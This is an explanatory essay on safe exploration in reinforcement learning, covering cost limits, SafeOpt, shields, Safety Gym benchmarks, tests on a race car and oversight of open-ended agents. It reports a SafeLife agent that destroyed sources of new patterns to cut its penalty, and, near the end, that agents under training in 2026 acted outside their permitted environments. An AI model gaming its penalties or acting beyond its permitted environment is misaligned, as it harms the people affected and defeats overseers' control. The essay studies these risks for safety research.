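An agent that has no mentor and cannot safely stand still needs some other protection while it learns. Safe exploration means learning about an environment while keeping the chance of serious harm within a set limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is impossible without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify that a policy is safe without assuming something about the environment. Every method therefore relies on its designers' assumptions and can fail if they are wrong.

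### Constrained learning

In constrained learning, the designers give the agent a second signal, a cost, which measures harm separately from reward. They also set a limit, d, on the total cost the agent may expect to cause in an episode, which is one run of the task. The agent then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost. A common way to solve this is to put a price on harm:

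1. The agent runs its current policy for several episodes and records the rewards and costs.
2. It adjusts the policy to raise J_r − λJ_c, where λ is the price of one unit of cost.
3. If the average cost was above d, it raises λ. If the cost was below d, it lowers λ, though never below zero.
4. It returns to step 1.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 10 extra points but causes 4 extra units of harm. If each unit of harm subtracts 1 point, the robot takes the shortcut because it still gains 6 points. The penalty rises while the robot's average harm exceeds the limit, and once it passes 2.5 points per unit, the robot stops taking the shortcut. By then it has caused harm on every trip. Vignola and colleagues note that methods of this kind guarantee only that the final policy will meet the limit, and that the robot may exceed it during learning. That is acceptable in a simulator,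 but not where the first violation could be irreversible.

The limit also applies to the average harm per episode. With a limit of 25, an agent may cause one unit of harm on 25 steps of every episode, or no harm in 39 episodes and 1,000 units in the fortieth. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, make this objection and propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of harmful steps. Their measure separates prolonged violations from occasional ones, but a single-step disaster would still score low.

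*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports that constrained learners still violate their constraints when the limit is set to zero. An automatic search found an extra cost to add to the original one, and agents trained with it reached zero violations. But this result, too, describes the policies at the end of training.

Designers can also choose a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* describes an early test on a grid of living patterns, where agents earned reward for building some patterns and removing others. To discourage side effects, the designers subtracted a penalty whenever a cell changed from its starting state. One agent became too cautious to build anything. On a board that changed by itself, another agent destroyed the sources of new patterns because stopping change reduced its penalty. In a navigation task, even a slight penalty left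 agents unable to find the exit and did not make them much safer.

### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is meant to prevent harm during the search as well as at the end. The designers supply a starting point they know to be safe, a threshold below which results are unacceptable, and a bound on how quickly results can change between neighbouring points. The agent then works as follows:

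1. It uses its measurements so far to calculate the range of plausible values at every point.
2. It marks a point as safe if the lowest plausible value there is no worse than the threshold.
3. Among the safe points, it considers those that could be the best and those that could enlarge the safe region.
4. It measures the most uncertain of these and returns to step 1.

In one dimension, suppose the threshold is 0, the value at the starting point is 2, and the slope is never steeper than 1. At a distance of x from the start, the value cannot be lower than 2 − x, so the agent may move up to 2 units. If it moves 2 units and gets a reading of 1.5, it may go another 1.5 units, to 3.5 units from the start. If a reading could be too high by 0.3, the agent has to subtract 0.3 from it, which limits the first move to 1.7 units.

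Now suppose that the value falls to 0 at position 4, stays negative until position 5, and then climbs to 6 at position 11. Because the slope is at most 1, the value at any position x before the gap is at most 4 − x. A measurement there lets the agent go no further than

x + (4 − x) = 4.

The agent will never get past that point, however many measurements it takes, even though the gap is only one unit wide and the best point beyond it is three times as good as the start.

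More careful calculation would not help, because everything the agent can measure on its own side also fits a landscape in which the value never recovers, where a jump across the gap would be a disaster. Vignola and colleagues likewise guarantee a nearly optimal policy only among the safe policies that the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe changes. The designers or a mentor could supply a second safe starting point on the far side. With several dimensions, there may also be a safe way around the gap.

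SafeOpt can still escape some local optima, because it may cross a valley of poor results as long as they stay above the threshold.

The method guarantees safety only if the true slope never exceeds the assumed one. If the true slope can be 3, a move of 2 units could take the value from 2 to −4. Designers can guard against this by assuming a slope of 4, but that limits the agent's first move to half a unit. The method also becomes harder to use as problems grow. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that it has worked on real systems but handles only a few parameters, and typically ignores how one action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next.

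### Shielding

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The designers supply a rule, a model that predicts whether an action will break it, and a safe alternative:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts what would follow.
3. If the action would break the rule, or make a later breach unavoidable, the shield replaces it with the safe alternative.
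4. The agent observes the result and learns from it.

The third step requires looking ahead. A robot that moves at 4 metres a second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop, so a shield that checks only whether the next movement would hit a wall acts too late. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 8 metres to stop. A shield that still uses the dry-floor figure starts braking only 4 metres from the wall, and the robot hits it at about 2.8 metres a second.

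A shield cannot prevent harm that its rule does not cover, and it takes work to set up. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that shields and cost limits protect hardware from catastrophic collisions, but that such systems often need special hardware and complex coordination between robots. Its own method instead uses simple geometric rules, which also depend on what the designers know about the workspace.

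Blocking actions also reduces what the agent can find out. According to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such safety layer keeps robots safe with little computation but slows learning, especially early in training. If the agent must estimate the constraint from data, errors in the estimate may restrict the agent further.

Wendl and colleagues combine a shield with a cost limit. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, which the designers obtain from a simulator or earlier data. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the agent switches to the cautious policy immediately. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent may take an action with an estimate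 of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7.

An agent may never learn to avoid danger if a shield always protects it. SOOPER addresses this by training the agent in a learned model of the world, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives only a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected, so it learns to avoid the takeover whenever it can safely collect more. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations that the model predicts poorly. The data from these visits reduce the model's uncertainty, which gradually allows more actions to pass the check.

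### Safety Gym and its successors

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing agents that learn under constraints. *Safe CoR* (2024) describes two of them. In one, a robot has to reach a goal without entering eight hazard areas. In the other, it has to press the correct button out of four while avoiding five hazard areas and four moving obstacles. *Safe CoR* sets the limit for the first task at 0.025 violations per step, which allows 25 violations in a 1,000-step episode.

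These limits permit a lot of harm during training. In the simulator, each step in violation adds 1 to the cost and the episode continues, so an agent that exactly meets the limit of 25 per episode for 10,000 episodes spends 250,000 steps in violation. If one in 10,000 of those steps wrecked a real robot, training would wreck 25 robots. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) describes entering an unsafe zone as undesirable but "not deadly". Safety Gym therefore tests whether an agent can limit repeated, minor harm, but provides little evidence of how it would avoid a single fatal mistake.

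*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extended the benchmark and tested single-agent algorithms on 40 navigation tasks and six tasks with speed limits. It reports reward relative to that of an ordinary learner and safety cost relative to the limit, so readers can see when an algorithm earns a high reward but exceeds the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that violations, depending on the task, include touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and moving too fast.

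On eight of these tasks, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two new methods with an unconstrained learner and several constrained ones. The new methods committed substantially fewer violations than the unconstrained learner, but did not eliminate them, and earned competitive rewards. The method that could earn higher rewards also varied more from run to run.

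### Learning on real robots

Vignola and colleagues' method, SBSRL, protects the agent against errors in its own predictions. The agent draws many possible models of how the world responds to its actions, all consistent with its data so far. It may use a policy only if every model predicts a cost below the limit, with some margin. For example, if the limit is 25 and five models predict costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50, the agent can't use the policy, even though the average is only 10.

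SBSRL also requires each policy to visit situations where the agent's predictions are uncertain enough. If the policy that looks best already does so, the agent uses it. When no safe policy would provide enough information, the agent stops exploring.

Both teams tested their methods in simulation and on a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them.

| Test | Reward | Cost |
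|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues, five simulated tasks | Similar to or better than other methods that met the limit | Within the limit throughout |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car, five runs | About twice the starting policy's | Within the limit throughout |
| Vignola and colleagues, two simulated tasks, five runs each | Close to the best possible | Within the limit throughout |
| Vignola and colleagues, race car, three runs | Higher than the starting policy's | Within the limit throughout |

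When Vignola and colleagues applied the limit only to the average prediction, the learner exceeded it in both simulated tasks and behaved less safely on the car. This is good evidence that a learner has to allow for its own uncertainty.

The car could hit things and still stay within the limit, which in Vignola and colleagues' test applied to the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions. Their proof requires a starting policy whose expected energy loss is strictly below the limit. Since this loss cannot be negative, the limit has to be above zero, which allows some collisions. The tests on the car are also small. Even if 45 per cent of training runs exceeded the limit, five runs in a row would all stay within it about one time in 20.

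The mathematical guarantees do not fully cover the car either. Vignola and colleagues' proof requires a number of sampled models that grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the situation. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, and on the car they used a small group of neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Both methods also assume that someone returns the agent to a starting position after each episode, and both teams leave learning without resets to future work.

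*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that, with high probability, keeps the policy within its safety limit throughout training if the first policy is safe. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks to the permitted level. The researchers trained policies in simulation and transferred them without further training to a humanoid robot and a small drone, and the drone flew between waypoints without colliding. The real robots did not explore, so the hardware tests do not show whether the method would keep them safe while they learned.

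### Simulators and playgrounds

Violations in a simulator are harmless, but the agent eventually has to act in the real world, which the simulator only resembles. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) expected many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from failures in the transfer from simulation to reality. They suggested a test that needs only two simulators. An agent trains in the cruder one and is then tested in the more accurate one, which stands in for reality. With POET, for example, researchers could change the physical constants of the terrains and see which agents still cross them. Ecoffet et al. acknowledged that a second simulator does not fully represent the real world.

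Cloos and colleagues proposed safe playgrounds as a result of the experiment in which language-model agents gained useful knowledge from 30 hours on a simulated island. They warn that an agent that sets its own goals may follow instructions less reliably and become harder to oversee. Such an agent should therefore play only in suitable places, not on a road or in a factory. Their own playground was a sandbox (a closed software environment) that recorded all the agents' actions so that people could monitor and audit them.

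A recording lets people find a dangerous habit before they give the agent real work, but only the sandbox stops the agent from doing damage in the meantime. However, a sandbox can make an agent careless, as restarts without penalty did in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Free-play periods

In *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, the essayist Gwern suggests building a protected period of free play into training. He starts with Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, which learned in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube. The simulator varied its physical settings between episodes, so Dactyl had to adapt to each version. It might have learned a lot by first stretching and shaking for a few seconds, but that would have dropped the cube. Dropping it brought a large penalty and ended the episode, so training taught Dactyl to be careful from the start.

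Gwern proposes setting every reward and penalty to zero for the first n steps of each episode, then continuing as usual. Training would still reinforce an early action if it led to higher rewards later. Suppose a robot loses 4 points by fumbling early on while it tests its grip, then gains 3 extra points later because of the test. Ordinary training discourages the test because the net result is −1. With a free-play period, the fumbles carry no penalty, so the test is worth 3 points and the robot learns to do it.

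The agent would need no bonus for novelty, so a noisy television would not attract it unless watching helped with the task. The free-play period could be short, perhaps ten seconds of warming up before a five-minute game of robot football. Free play would teach an agent how to investigate each new environment, but it would not teach the agent to give up reward in one episode for knowledge that helps only in later ones.

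Gwern writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has tried this. LaMer, which gave early attempts credit for later successes, offers some indirect support. But early attempts could also earn reward, so the experiment did not test free play itself.

The proposal becomes riskier when early damage is real. Gwern says that nobody would want a humanoid robot that flailed about and broke things every time it started up. He considers several responses:

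- The designers could change nothing. If the hand drops the cube during free play, it cannot earn rewards afterwards, so it learns to avoid that risk.
- They could reset the environment after free play, which is possible only in a simulator. The agent would keep a record of what it had learned.
- They could tell the agent whether free play is in progress, then shorten the period or leave it out on a real robot.
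- They could vary the length of free play at random. The agent would have to work out whether early actions were free, and could take greater risks as it became more certain.

The first response works only if the damage lowers the agent's own later reward. If the early fumbles break someone else's property, the agent still learns that testing its grip is worth 3, even though the true result is −1. A real robot would therefore need a cost limit or a shield that stays active during free play.

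### The debate over open-ended systems

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that open-ended systems are hard to keep safe because they are unpredictable by definition. People can't check a system's outputs in advance if they can't foresee them. A system that keeps making scientific discoveries might produce the recipe for a dangerous virus. A trained agent's reward gives some indication of what it will do, but an open-ended system may have no fixed reward. Its goals can also change, so a safety test it passed earlier may no longer apply.

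Sheth and colleagues call for continuous oversight, limits on the search and repeated safety evaluations. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues more specifically that researchers must address these agents' safety problems before large-scale deployment, because existing safety frameworks alone are unlikely to solve them.

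Unpredictable outputs are not necessarily dangerous, however. AlphaGo could surprise people only by where it placed stones on a board. What an output can affect matters at least as much as whether anyone foresaw it. Hughes and colleagues' definition also requires that future outputs become easier to predict with further study. Sheth and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against relying on a single safety test, and it supports their call for oversight that continues as the system changes.

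Ecoffet and colleagues had raised many of these questions five years earlier but offered few confident answers. They distinguish what a designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, evolution rewards reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control. They think this kind of divergence can be good as well as dangerous, because much of what people value depends on it.

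Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether anyone can steer such a process. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring predictability directly by running a search for a while, making several copies, continuing each with different random choices and seeing how far the results diverge.

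Sheth and colleagues also present the opposing views that too many precautions could hold back useful discoveries, that present systems may be too weak to do much harm, and that control may be impossible anyway. The second view is harder to defend now that, in 2026, agents under training have acted outside their permitted environments and OpenAI has paused work in response. Even if the third view is right and people cannot control what a system tries, they can still limit the damage it does by restricting what it can reach.

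A more promising reply is that designers can limit exploration without ending it. Sheth and colleagues partly agree. They write that fixed rules remove some of the search space, but the system can still explore the rest and remain open-ended. They suggest combining novelty search with shields, or penalising new behaviour when its estimated risk is too high, much as SafeOpt does.

The difficulty is recognising the forbidden region without entering it. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem selective discovery, and propose a simple benchmark in which a search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that makes the robot hit a wall. A rule against hitting walls is easy to write, but an open-ended system is supposed to produce things its designers did not anticipate, and they cannot easily write a rule or set a penalty for those.

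A sandbox requires less foresight because it can contain outputs that nobody has classified as safe or unsafe. But a discovery is useful only once it leaves the sandbox, and someone then has to judge whether it is safe.
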